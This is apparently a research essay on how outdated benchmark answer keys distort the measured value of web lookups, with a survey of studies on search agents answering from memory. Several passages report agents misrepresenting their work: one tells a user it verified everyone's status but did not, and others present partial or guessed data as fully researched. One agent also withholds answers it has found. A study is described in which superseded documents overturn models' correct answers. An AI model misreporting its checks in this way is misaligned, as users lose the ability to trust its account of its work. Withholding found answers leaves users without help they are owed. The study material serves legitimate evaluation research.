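*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a fixed-collection version of BrowseComp, reports that some of the original answers were wrong from the start. In one case, the question's author had confused two people with the same name. It also dropped 13 questions with more than one valid answer and 42 that depended on distances from Google Maps, which a fixed collection could not supply. Like the study by Dong and colleagues, it did not count answers that had been correct but later became outdated, so the share of outdated answers in GAIA, AssistantBench and BrowseComp remains uncertain.

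### The case for frozen keys

A frozen key makes results from different dates comparable. Suppose one agent scores 60% in March and another scores 65% in October. If someone replaced part of the key in between, the October agent may be better or the new questions may be easier. Running the March agent again would show which, but that costs money and is not always possible. Mialon and colleagues point out that companies can change the models behind their services, so even the same agent may give a different result later.

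A test with a frozen answer key is still not repeatable if the agent searches the live web, as the broken AssistantBench tasks show. BrowseComp-Plus therefore freezes the documents too. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes the result as controlled but relatively small.

When the documents an agent searches date from the same time as the answer key, the two should agree, so the agent does not lose points for looking up an answer and finding a newer one. An agent whose stored knowledge is more recent may still lose points unless it trusts the documents over that knowledge. BoolQ is a small-scale example because each question comes with a passage. When Jiang and colleagues added the passages to the prompts, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 percentage points, meaning its answers moved toward the old key.

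The work of writing a new key is another reason to keep an old one. At two hours per question, GAIA's 466 questions amount to more than 900 hours of work, which every team that reuses the key avoids. Automation reduces the labor but doesn't remove the problem. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses language-model agents to write questions about recent facts, but its planned updates are only yearly, because fresh knowledge is scarce and generating questions is expensive.

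Old answer keys can still rank agents sensibly. Gao and colleagues compared the rankings from several benchmarks with those from Search Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between search agents. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation was 0.76 for BrowseComp, which has a frozen key. It was 0.20 for LiveNewsBench, −0.11 for LiveSearchBench and −0.63 for LiveResearchBench. Each correlation was based on only four or five agents, so the exact values are unreliable, but they don't suggest that fresher questions automatically produce better rankings.

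An aging key would do little harm to rankings if it affected every agent equally, but the models in Jiang and colleagues' study differed. They estimate the effect on a model's overall score with this formula:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy on the old key + alignment gap × share of questions that are time-sensitive

On TruthfulQA, the adjustment raises GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.1 percentage points and lowers Llama-3-8B's by 1.5. Updating the answer key would therefore shift the comparison by about 4.5 points in favor of GPT-4o-mini, the model with more recent knowledge.

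## What a lookup is worth on the leaderboard and in use

If an old answer key lacks the museum's new closing time, an agent that checks the website is marked wrong and still charged for the lookup. A short calculation shows the combined size of these two effects and when they make an agent that skips lookups appear to be better value.

### Two agents and three probabilities

Two more invented agents answer the same questions. Hazel always gives its stored answer, at 1 cent per question. Juniper looks up every answer, at 3 cents. Their scores depend on three probabilities:

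- *a* is the chance that a stored answer matches the answer key.
- *r* is the chance that a lookup returns the answer that is true today.
- *s* is the chance that the true answer has changed since the key's authors wrote it down.

The simplest version assumes the three are independent, so changed facts are no harder to remember or look up than others. It also assumes a wrong answer matches neither the old truth nor the new one.

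Hazel matches the key with probability *a*, but its answer is true today only if the fact has not changed, which has probability *a*(1 − *s*). Juniper gives today's answer with probability *r*, but earns the point only if the fact has not changed, which has probability *r*(1 − *s*). The gain from looking things up is Juniper's accuracy minus Hazel's:

measured gain = *r*(1 − *s*) − *a*

gain in use = *r* − *a*(1 − *s*)

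Subtracting the first from the second gives the amount by which the leaderboard understates the lookup:

understatement = *s*(*a* + *r*)

Changed questions count twice in this formula, because Hazel earns points for old answers and Juniper loses points for current ones.

Suppose *a* is 0.90, *r* is 0.95 and *s* is 0.10. The table also shows a test with only questions whose answers never change.

| | Cost per question | Old key, 10% of answers outdated | Stable questions only | In use |
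|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 1¢ | 90.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| Juniper | 3¢ | 85.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gain from lookups | | −4.5 points | +5.0 points | +14.0 points |

With the old key, Juniper scores lower than Hazel and costs three times as much, so it falls off the cost-accuracy frontier. Yet Juniper's users would get 14 more correct answers in every hundred than Hazel's.

The stable test matches the policy of many benchmark designers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, limits one of its question sets to facts that are static or that the question ties to a date. In such a test *s* is zero, but users still ask questions whose answers change. Both agents are on the frontier and the ranking by accuracy is right, but the test undervalues the lookup, showing only 5 of the 14 points it adds in use. A buyer would conclude that each extra correct answer costs 40 cents, when in use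 it costs about 14.

An outdated answer key reverses the ranking only if *s* is greater than 1 − *a*/*r*, which is 5.3% for these two agents. Among the question sets that Jiang and colleagues examined, TruthfulQA was above this threshold by July 2025, with 7.2% of its answers outdated, while TriviaQA was well below it, at 0.8%. The 10% in the example is therefore high for a whole question set, though not for one focused on current affairs.

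### The value of information

The last column measures what decision analysts call the *value of information*, which is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before deciding. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Analysts calculate this value by comparing the expected result of deciding with the information to the expected result without it.

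Under this definition, even true information is worth nothing if it cannot change a decision. If the agent has stored 5 p.m. as the museum's closing time and the website lists the same time, the lookup was unnecessary. But the agent cannot know that beforehand, so the value of a lookup is an average over the cases where the page matches the stored answer and the cases where it corrects it.

Free information also never has negative value to someone who uses it well, since they can ignore it. But with the old key, Juniper would score 4.5 points less than Hazel even if lookups cost nothing. This is because lookups give Juniper better information about the world today, while the key scores answers against the world as it was. A developer who wanted only to maximize the score would turn lookups off even if they were free.

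Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to tool calls in *To Call or Not to Call*. They run a model on each task once without the tool and once with it, and call the difference in score the tool's utility. They point out that this utility cannot exceed the gap between the model's unaided score and a perfect score. Even a perfect lookup could therefore add at most 19 points to Hazel's score in use, and at most 10 on the stable test, where models already answer most questions correctly without one.

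The closest published rule for when to look something up comes from Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their agent earns 1 for a correct answer given directly and a smaller amount, γ, for a correct answer given after a retrieval. The agent should retrieve when

*r* × γ ≥ *a*

With the numbers above, retrieval is worthwhile on stable questions if γ is at least 0.947, so that a lookup reduces the reward for a correct answer by no more than 5.3%. In use, the stored answer is right only 81% of the time, so retrieval is worthwhile even if it reduces the reward by 14.7%. With the old key, *r* falls to 0.855 and retrieval is not worthwhile for any γ up to 1. Ding and colleagues also train agents on this reward and judge correctness against fixed reference answers. If some of those answers were outdated, the agent would learn to retrieve too rarely.

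### How the gap grows as the key ages

The chance that an answer has changed, *s*, depends on how old the key is. Search engines face a similar problem, because they keep copies of web pages and must decide how often to fetch each one again. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, define the freshness of such a collection as the share of copies that still match the original. They assume that each page changes at random at its own constant average rate, λ, however long ago it last changed. This is called a Poisson process, and under it the chance that an item has changed at least once after time *t* is

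*s* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

If the museum changes its hours once every two years on average, λ is 0.5 per year. The chance that a recorded closing time is out of date is then 39% after one year and 63% after two. The two-year figure is below 100% because the changes come at irregular intervals, so some two-year periods contain several changes and others contain none.

The next table applies the formula to a whole answer key whose facts change once every 20 years on average, so λ is 0.05. Hazel's knowledge dates from when the key was written.

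| Age of key | Answers changed | Hazel on the key | Juniper on the key | Hazel in use | Juniper in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 95.0% |
| 2 years | 9.5% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| 5 years | 22.1% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 70.1% | 95.0% |

Juniper leads on the new key but falls behind Hazel after about 13 months, although neither agent has changed. Juniper's score falls even though its answers stay equally good for users, and Hazel keeps the same score with answers that get worse for users each year.

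To test the model, Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the intervals between changes closely followed the predicted curve. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still describes the assumption as the most standard one in the field. But a page can change because of a new advertisement or a corrected typo, so rates measured on pages cannot be used for facts. For facts, figures published by Jiang and colleagues imply rates of very roughly 0.05 to 0.17 a year among time-sensitive questions, and much lower rates for whole question sets.

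Many facts also change on a schedule. Pletenev and colleagues separate expected changes, such as the next Winter Olympic host, from occasional ones, such as a footballer's club, and less predictable ones, such as the largest economy in Africa. The next host changes on a known date every four years, so the chance that a recorded answer is outdated jumps on that date instead of rising smoothly.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) tests the constant rate more directly, using the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. In every group of facts, those that had already lasted a long time were less likely to be replaced than newer ones. A constant rate would therefore predict too few changes in a key's early years and too many in its later ones. The same pattern would appear even if each fact had its own constant rate, because the fast-changing facts are replaced first, leaving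 the slow ones.

For a benchmark, the mix of changing and fixed answers probably matters most. Suppose a fifth of the questions have answers that change once every two years on average and the rest never change. The average rate is 0.1 changes a year, and applying the formula to that average predicts that 39% of the key will be outdated after five years. The correct figure for the mixture is 18%, and it can never exceed 20% because the other answers never change. The key becomes outdated fastest at first, with 8% outdated after one year.

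### When lookups win on any key

An old answer key discourages lookups only if the agent's stored answers are good enough, because the measured gain from a lookup is still positive whenever *r*(1 − *s*) is greater than *a*.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* by Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tests five commercial models on multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say that there is not enough information. Half of the questions concern news from two days in November 2025, which the researchers believe came after the models' training ended. Without search, the models answered between 19% and 39% of these correctly. With search, GPT-5 mini rose from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast from 24% to 83%. For GPT-5 mini, more than half of the answer key would have to be outdated before skipping the search became the better choice.

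The other half of the questions concerned widely known facts, and every model got at least 98.5% of them right without search, so a lookup could add at most 1.5 percentage points. On a leaderboard made of such questions, answering from memory is the cheapest strategy, and it is also a sensible one for those questions.

If a question cannot be answered without searching, *a* is close to zero and the measured gain is *r*(1 − *s*). Much of BrowseComp consists of such questions. An outdated answer key lowers every agent's score there but gives none of them a reason to stop searching.

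The choice returns in a milder form once the agent has found an answer and is deciding whether to verify it. Suppose the answer it holds is currently true with probability *h*, and a verification call would raise this to *v*. Both answers come from today's web, so the old key marks them down equally:

measured gain from verifying = (*v* − *h*)(1 − *s*)

If 10% of the answer key is outdated, the leaderboard still shows 90% of the benefit of a lookup, so the incentive to skip this kind of check comes almost entirely from its cost.

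### Relaxing the assumptions

On questions whose answers have not changed, the key agrees with the world, so the measured gain and the gain in use are the same. Any difference between them comes from the changed questions. For those, let *O* be the chance of giving the old answer and *N* the chance of giving the new one, with a subscript S for stored answers and L for lookups. Without assuming independence or anything about wrong answers, the understatement is

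*s* × [(*O*_S − *N*_S) + (*N*_L − *O*_L)]

In the original assumptions, *O*_S is 0.90, *N*_L is 0.95 and the other two are zero. The table below varies these four values but keeps *s* at 10% and the assumptions for unchanged questions the same.

| Changed questions | Hazel on the key | Juniper on the key | Measured gain | Gain in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 90.0% | 85.5% | −4.5 points | +14.0 points |
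| Lookups return the new answer 70% of the time | 90.0% | 85.5% | −4.5 points | +11.5 points |
| As above, and the old answer 25% of the time | 90.0% | 88.0% | −2.0 points | +11.5 points |
| Stored answers are as good for new facts as for old ones | 81.0% | 85.5% | +4.5 points | +5.0 points |

The second row assumes a lower reliability because 95% is too optimistic for changed facts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing subjects. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 48.6% right from memory and 70.1% with search. On the easiest of the three question sets, search raised its score from 69.4% to 85.7%. Some of these failures reflect the difficulty of the questions, which often require several steps of reasoning. But the paper also found that the leading models often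 retrieved all the evidence they needed and still answered wrongly, mainly because other pages contradicted it. Lower reliability reduces the gain in use, but most of the gain remains in the example.

Some failed lookups return the old answer, as in the third row. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger gave models questions they could already answer correctly, adding to each one genuine but superseded document, such as withdrawn medical guidance. These documents overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Among smaller open models, they changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even when the prompt did not tell the model to follow the document. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so these figures do not show how often a real search returns an outdated page. An agent that follows such a page gives its user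 a wrong answer but earns the point if the answer key is also out of date.

The last row has the largest effect. The original calculation assumes Hazel's knowledge is as old as the key, but developers keep training new models on newer text. If Hazel has learned the new facts as thoroughly as the old ones, the key penalizes its current answers almost as often as Juniper's. The leaderboard then shows 4.5 of the 5 points a lookup is worth.

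Real models fall somewhere between the first row and the last. GPT-4o-mini is nearer the last, since it gave the new answer more often than the old one on the outdated questions in all five sets that Jiang and colleagues studied. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. When asked for the latest instance of recurring events, such as the most recent Winter Olympics, these models gave an answer that was current at the end of their training data for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. A model can therefore have read about a change and still give the old answer. When a fact changes after training ends, the first row applies to every model.

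Independence matters less. Pletenev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, working from memory, was less accurate on changeable questions than on permanent ones in all six question sets they tested. On Natural Questions, it scored 34.4% on changeable questions and 39.9% on permanent ones, although outdated reference answers may explain part of the gap. If Hazel's accuracy dropped by a similar proportion, it would have memorized the old answer to about 78% of the changed questions instead of 90%. If its overall score stayed at 90%, the gain in use would fall from 14 points to about 13.

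### Agents that choose when to look

Hazel never looks anything up and Juniper always does, while most real agents decide question by question. Larch, a third invented agent, looks up an answer only when the fact has changed and otherwise relies on the same stored answers as Hazel.

| | Old key | Stable questions only | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 90.0% at 1¢ | 90.0% at 1¢ | 81.0% at 1¢ |
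| Larch | 81.0% at 1.2¢ | 90.0% at 1¢ | 90.5% at 1.2¢ |
| Juniper | 85.5% at 3¢ | 95.0% at 3¢ | 95.0% at 3¢ |

Larch provides 9.5 of Juniper's 14 extra points in use for a tenth of the extra cost, so many buyers would prefer it to both of the others. It has the lowest score with the old key because it makes lookups only where the result will be marked wrong. On stable questions it makes no lookups, and its results are identical to Hazel's. A benchmark of only stable facts therefore cannot distinguish an agent that checks when it needs to from one that never checks.

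No real agent can tell in advance exactly which facts have changed. Wu and colleagues measured how far GPT-5.5 was from ideal selection when describing people and things mentioned in real chat logs. It scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it searched every time. When it chose whether to search, it did so for 32% of the items and scored 0.85. Choosing the better result for each item in hindsight would have given 0.94 with searches on 39% of them, so the model searched about as often as it should have, but for the wrong items.

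Products also differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several of them. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Switching search off on the prompts where each had chosen to search lowered GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality rating from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, but slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's, from 3.29 to 3.41. Claude's extra searches would be wasteful even on a leaderboard with a perfect answer key, and it is right for a cost column to penalize them.

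Agents seem to decide whether to search partly by the kind of question. Pletenev and colleagues found that whether a question's answer can change predicted GPT-4o's searches more than twice as well as any measure of model uncertainty they tried. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the widely known facts, which is close to what Larch does. But wording matters as well. Of the news questions, 58% contained a cue such as a year or "recent", which a question about when the museum closes on Thursday lacks. The researchers scored each model by counting the questions on which it searched and answered correctly, then subtracting those on which it failed to act on its lack of knowledge. As a share of all the questions, this score was about 0.84 with a cue and 0.57 without one.

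## Search agents that answer from memory

When someone asks what time a museum closes, an agent with a stored answer may give it without searching. Another agent may look up the museum's ticket prices, read two pages, and then give the closing time it already had. This is a *hollow lookup*, one that fetches text without testing the assumption on which the answer depends. A hollow lookup costs as much as a useful one, whereas skipping the lookup saves money. Recent experiments have found both behaviors in agents with working search tools.

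### Answering BrowseComp without searching

An agent's *closed-book accuracy* is the share of questions it gets right without any tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions this way, though accuracy should be close to zero because the questions are supposed to require persistent searching. Each model had four attempts at each question, and a question counted as answered if any attempt was right.

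The 44.5% belongs to a single model, MiniMax M2.5, and four attempts help a model that guesses. If every question were equally hard and each attempt were right with probability *p*, the chance of at least one right answer in four would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^4

This equals 44.5% when *p* is 13.7%. If the model instead gave the same answer on all four attempts, a single attempt would also score 44.5%. The accuracy of one attempt must lie between these figures, so the model can answer some BrowseComp questions from memory alone, but possibly far fewer than 44.5% of them.

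A model's score with tools does not show how much it relied on memory. With search switched on, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of the questions within four attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 69.8%. Search contributed 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek's. The two would look similar on a leaderboard, although DeepSeek depends far more on search.

Memory also lowers an agent's costs. Agents finished a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, which the researchers attribute to agents already suspecting the answer and needing only a search or two to confirm it. An agent that has to discover the answer takes more steps and uses more tokens, which costs more. An agent with wide knowledge can therefore look like an efficient searcher on a chart of accuracy against cost.

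### Searching when the evidence is missing

The same researchers tested what agents do when a search cannot confirm a guess. They used BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection, because its creators had labeled the documents that support each answer. They removed those documents and let six models search the rest, which included pages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. The average score, again over four attempts, was 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% when searching the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5's score fell the most, by 36.5 points, and Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score with search, 2.3%.

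*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the fall as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and struggle when they can't confirm it. But the instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt urged the model to make its best guess when uncertain, while the default prompt for the search agents asked for cross-checked evidence and warned against unsupported speculation. An agent that found no support and declined to guess scored zero, even though it was following its instructions and many users would prefer no answer to a confident guess.

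The traces provide more direct evidence. For each query, the researchers checked whether its key information had first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries started from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs. Guessing and then checking is a reasonable way to solve a puzzle, but the check is useful only if its result can change the answer, and the agents often failed to use what they found. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some agents may have used it later, so these figures are probably a little low.

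### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep agents from answering from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the set was built, such as a minor film release, a software vulnerability or a sports result. The team left out widely reported events because models can pick them up quickly through further training. Separate reviewers then looked for older pages that would answer each question and discarded the question if they found enough.

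Closed-book accuracy on these questions was below 2% for every model. *EvoBrowseComp*, whose questions also concern fresh facts, reports accuracy below 11% without tools. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts. The paper's summary reports that scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but its detailed results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging about 29.

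| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The order changed too, although the same three models led both lists. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and MiniMax M2.5, which had the best closed-book score on BrowseComp, came last. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

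The researchers gave both sets of questions to people who had not written any of them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which makes memory a likelier explanation for the drop than harder questions. Another possible cause is the search engine that all the agents used, which may cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones.

The team removed facts that might change within the 90 days, such as league standings and box-office totals, so these questions test whether an agent can find new information but not whether it detects that a fact has changed. An agent has to search for the closing time of a museum that opened last month because it has no stored answer, but its stored closing time for an older museum may be out of date.

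### Two questions about the same change

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, study the second situation. One of their examples is the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about the museum by name, it searched, learned of the closure and suggested alternatives. But when they asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

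Their benchmark tests this contrast with pairs of questions. A *direct* question asks about the change itself, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. An *indirect* question does not mention the person, but its answer depends on the change. In Hoare's case, the indirect question asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. Hoare died in March 2026, so an agent that suggests inviting him has given a stale answer. The direct question shows whether the agent can find the change, and the gap between the two scores shows how often it fails to account for a change it could have found.

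The changes come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and date from February to June 2026, after the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers report. They include 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office, with no other types of change. A language model wrote five indirect questions for each change.

An agent could avoid naming Hoare by luck, so the researchers filtered the questions separately for each model. They asked each question three times with search disabled and kept it only if the model recommended the affected person every time. The test used up to 200 of the remaining questions in each category. If the agent leaves that person out when search is enabled, that is good evidence that it discovered the change.

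The filter makes every question a *changed item* for that model, meaning that the correct answer has changed from the one the model has stored. An agent's *stale-answer rate* is the share of changed items on which it gives the old answer, which here is 100% minus its accuracy on the indirect questions. The filter also selects the questions a model is most likely to answer from memory, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary requests. It kept only 9% of the candidate questions about deaths for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

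The researchers tested eight models from the first half of 2026 at low and high reasoning effort. For seven of them, low effort meant turning off extended reasoning. Each model ran in a shared scaffold with one search tool, and most also ran with their provider's own search system. The table shows the median gap between direct and indirect accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Low effort | High effort |
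|---|---|---|
| Deaths, provider's own search | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Deaths, shared scaffold | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Terms of office, provider's own search | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Terms of office, shared scaffold | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The agents could usually find the facts when asked directly. At high effort, nearly every configuration answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. Benchmarks that spell out what to find resemble these direct questions, so they give little information about the tendency to answer from memory. Phukan and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller for terms of office because officeholders change routinely, which makes models more likely to check.

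### Runs with no search

The shared scaffold recorded every query. Its instructions gave the current date and the model's training cutoff, and told the model to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Many runs still contained no search. To compare models, Phukan and colleagues gave five of them the same 200 indirect questions about deaths. At low effort, GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not search on 56.5%. The three models with openly available weights skipped searching on at most 30%.

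| Model | Stale-answer rate, low effort | Stale-answer rate, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5% | 28.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 40.0% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 18.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.5% | 21.0% |

Because of the filter, almost any answer that GPT-5.4 gives without searching will be wrong. It didn't search on 58.5% of the questions, which limited its accuracy to about 41.5%, however well it used the searches it did make. At high effort it searched on 97.5% of the questions and had the lowest stale-answer rate of the five.

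Claude Opus 4.7 was not in this comparison, but it skipped even more searches on its own set of questions about deaths, 68% at low effort and 23% at high effort. No other model skipped more than 8% at high effort. When Opus 4.7 made at least two searches, it answered 78% to 79% of the questions correctly, close to the median of 82% for the other configurations, so its problem was that it often failed to search.

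The low-effort figures probably overstate how often people encounter this behavior in products. At low effort, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 57.5% of the indirect questions about deaths with OpenAI's own search system, compared with 35.5% in the shared scaffold. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 58.5% and 26.5%. Even with the providers' own systems, more than 40% of the answers were stale.

The study reports query counts but no dollar costs. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made a median of 16 queries per question about a death. At the flat fee of a tenth of a cent per query that Liu and colleagues used, those queries would cost 1.6 cents, before the cost of reading the results and of the extra reasoning. That expense would appear in a leaderboard's cost column, but the benefit might not appear in its accuracy column, depending on the questions.

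In HAL's results, longer reasoning often failed to raise accuracy, so the cheaper setting looks sensible. But on the indirect questions about deaths, higher effort improved accuracy for 12 of 13 model-scaffold combinations, with a median gain of 31.5 points. The two studies tested different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a buyer who chose a setting from a chart without changed items could easily pick the one that skips the most lookups.

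Lower effort does not always have this effect. Kimi K2.6 did about equally well at both effort levels because it already searched for most of the changes at the lower level.

### What the failed agents searched for

Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures in the shared scaffold into four groups, using a language model whose labels they checked by hand:

- In a *reasoning error*, the agent had retrieved evidence of the change and still gave the old answer.
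- In an *ineffective explicit search*, it asked whether the old fact still held but did not find the change.
- In an *indirect search*, it asked about something that could have revealed the change, such as the person's recent activities.
- In the remaining failures, it did not search or searched only for other things.

For deaths, the last group made up at least 75% of the failures in 13 of 15 configurations. For terms of office, indirect searches and missing or unrelated searches together accounted for a median of 50%. Raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced missing or unrelated searches on deaths by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points, so more reasoning helped almost entirely by getting the agents to look for the change.

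A trace from Qwen3.7-Max at high effort shows how counting tool calls can overstate an agent's diligence. The user wanted to commission a new work from a veteran British artist known for drawing landscapes on an iPad. The agent made four searches about such artists, including one that named David Hockney, and recommended him. Hockney had died on June 11, 2026, but the agent never searched to find out whether he was alive.

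An agent can search for the right fact and still get it wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro checked whether the hot-rod pioneer Ed Iskenderian was still living with a search that included "alive 2025", but he had died in February 2026. The search returned reports of his birthday celebrations, and the agent told the user that it had verified everyone's current status, then recommended him. Qwen3.7-Max made a reasoning error. It retrieved a page stating that Viktor Orbán had been Hungary's prime minister until 2026, but it still listed him as the current one.

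Phukan and colleagues expect that telling agents to verify every fact they rely on would help but become expensive, because an agent would have to list its unstated assumptions, check each one for every candidate, and repeat this for any replacements. They suggest weighing both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. Frequency of change is a poor guide by itself, because a particular person's death is rare but rules out every recommendation that involves their future participation.

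### Guessing on AssistantBench

HAL is a leaderboard that reports cost. In its AssistantBench traces, Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents could raise their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. One agent, running on o4-mini, could not open an important review website and gave a value from what it called external knowledge. Another needed ten years of snowfall data, found data for only some of those years, and presented its estimate as if it covered the whole period.

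The trace analysis suggests that agents often answered without full support. A language model flagged answers for which the agent had not retrieved all the necessary evidence, such as a claim that a bar was wheelchair accessible when the agent had not checked any source. Excluding runs where the agent declined to answer, the model flagged 67% of the failures and 45% of the successes. People who reviewed 49 of the flagged runs agreed with 87% of the flags.

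AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they cannot find the information. Some models lost accuracy by following this instruction. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed, because it was not sure the information was sufficient. A blank answer adds nothing to accuracy, so an agent with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Guessing also saves the cost of further searches.

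HAL's traces also contain evidence that checking helps. When AssistantBench agents confirmed a key result with a second, independent source, they succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 55% when they did not. The difference may overstate the benefit, because an agent can compare two sources only after finding the first, which is easier on some tasks than on others. Still, the result counts against the idea that an accuracy score always favors the agent that checks least.

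### Experiments that change the price of searching

In the effort comparison, reasoning and searching changed together. To isolate the effect of cost, an experiment would have to keep the agent the same and change only what a search costs. Several experiments come close to this.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, ran the same agent with and without permission to search on 400 questions from HotpotQA and a similar set based on Wikipedia. They graded its answers against frozen reference answers. Permission to search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, while average token use rose from 1,069 to 6,829. The researchers then scored each run with the formula

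utility = correctness − *λ* × tokens / 1,000

where correctness is 1 or 0 and *λ* is the price of a thousand tokens divided by the value of one more correct answer. Applying the formula to their averages, with tokens at $1 per million, gives these scores:

| Value of a correct answer | Answering at once | Searching allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens ignored | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| 20 cents | 68.8 | 70.1 |
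| 10 cents | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| 5 cents | 67.2 | 59.9 |

The order reverses when a correct answer is worth about 14 cents. Below that value, a developer would do better on this test by switching search off for every question. Searching only where it helps would be better still, but it is hard to predict which questions those are. The benefit of searching varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, and the methods that Ning and colleagues trained on past results explained less than 2% of the variance. They used the prices only in scoring and did not show them to the agent, so the experiment measures a developer's incentive, not an agent's response to it.

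Ding and colleagues, whose agent knows how much a retrieval will reduce its reward, come closest to varying the pressure on the agent itself. Neither prompting nor ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, produced the best trade-off between retrieval penalties and accuracy, partly because the model misjudged its own knowledge. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 3 points, and giving the agent the corrected estimate helped it make better choices. Without such a correction, an agent that responds to retrieval penalties may skip the wrong lookups. The reference answers were fixed, so the experiment does not show how many stale answers a larger penalty would cause.

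Some developers build the price of searching into training. *AdaSearch* (2025) compares several reward formulas, including one that gives

1 − *λ* × number of searches

for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *λ* is 0.1, a correct answer from memory earns 1 and a correct answer after one search earns 0.9. If the training data still lists the museum's old closing time, the stale answer earns 1 and the current one earns nothing. *SAAS* (2026) objects that a uniform penalty ignores how much different questions depend on search. Its own reward charges for every search on questions that do not need one, and elsewhere only for searches beyond the necessary minimum. That protects useful lookups as long as the reference answers are current.

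A limit on tool calls also creates cost pressure, but it restricts what an agent can do without changing what it prefers. *DeepStress* (2026) notes that a low limit penalizes agents that search a lot, because they may run out of calls before answering. In its tests, rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only when the limit was above about 50 calls. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which asks questions about Korean topics, doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. *Look It Up* (2025) recommends allowing just one search for questions with stable answers. On fast-changing topics, it found that repeated searches had diminishing returns and were often a sign of poorly written queries.

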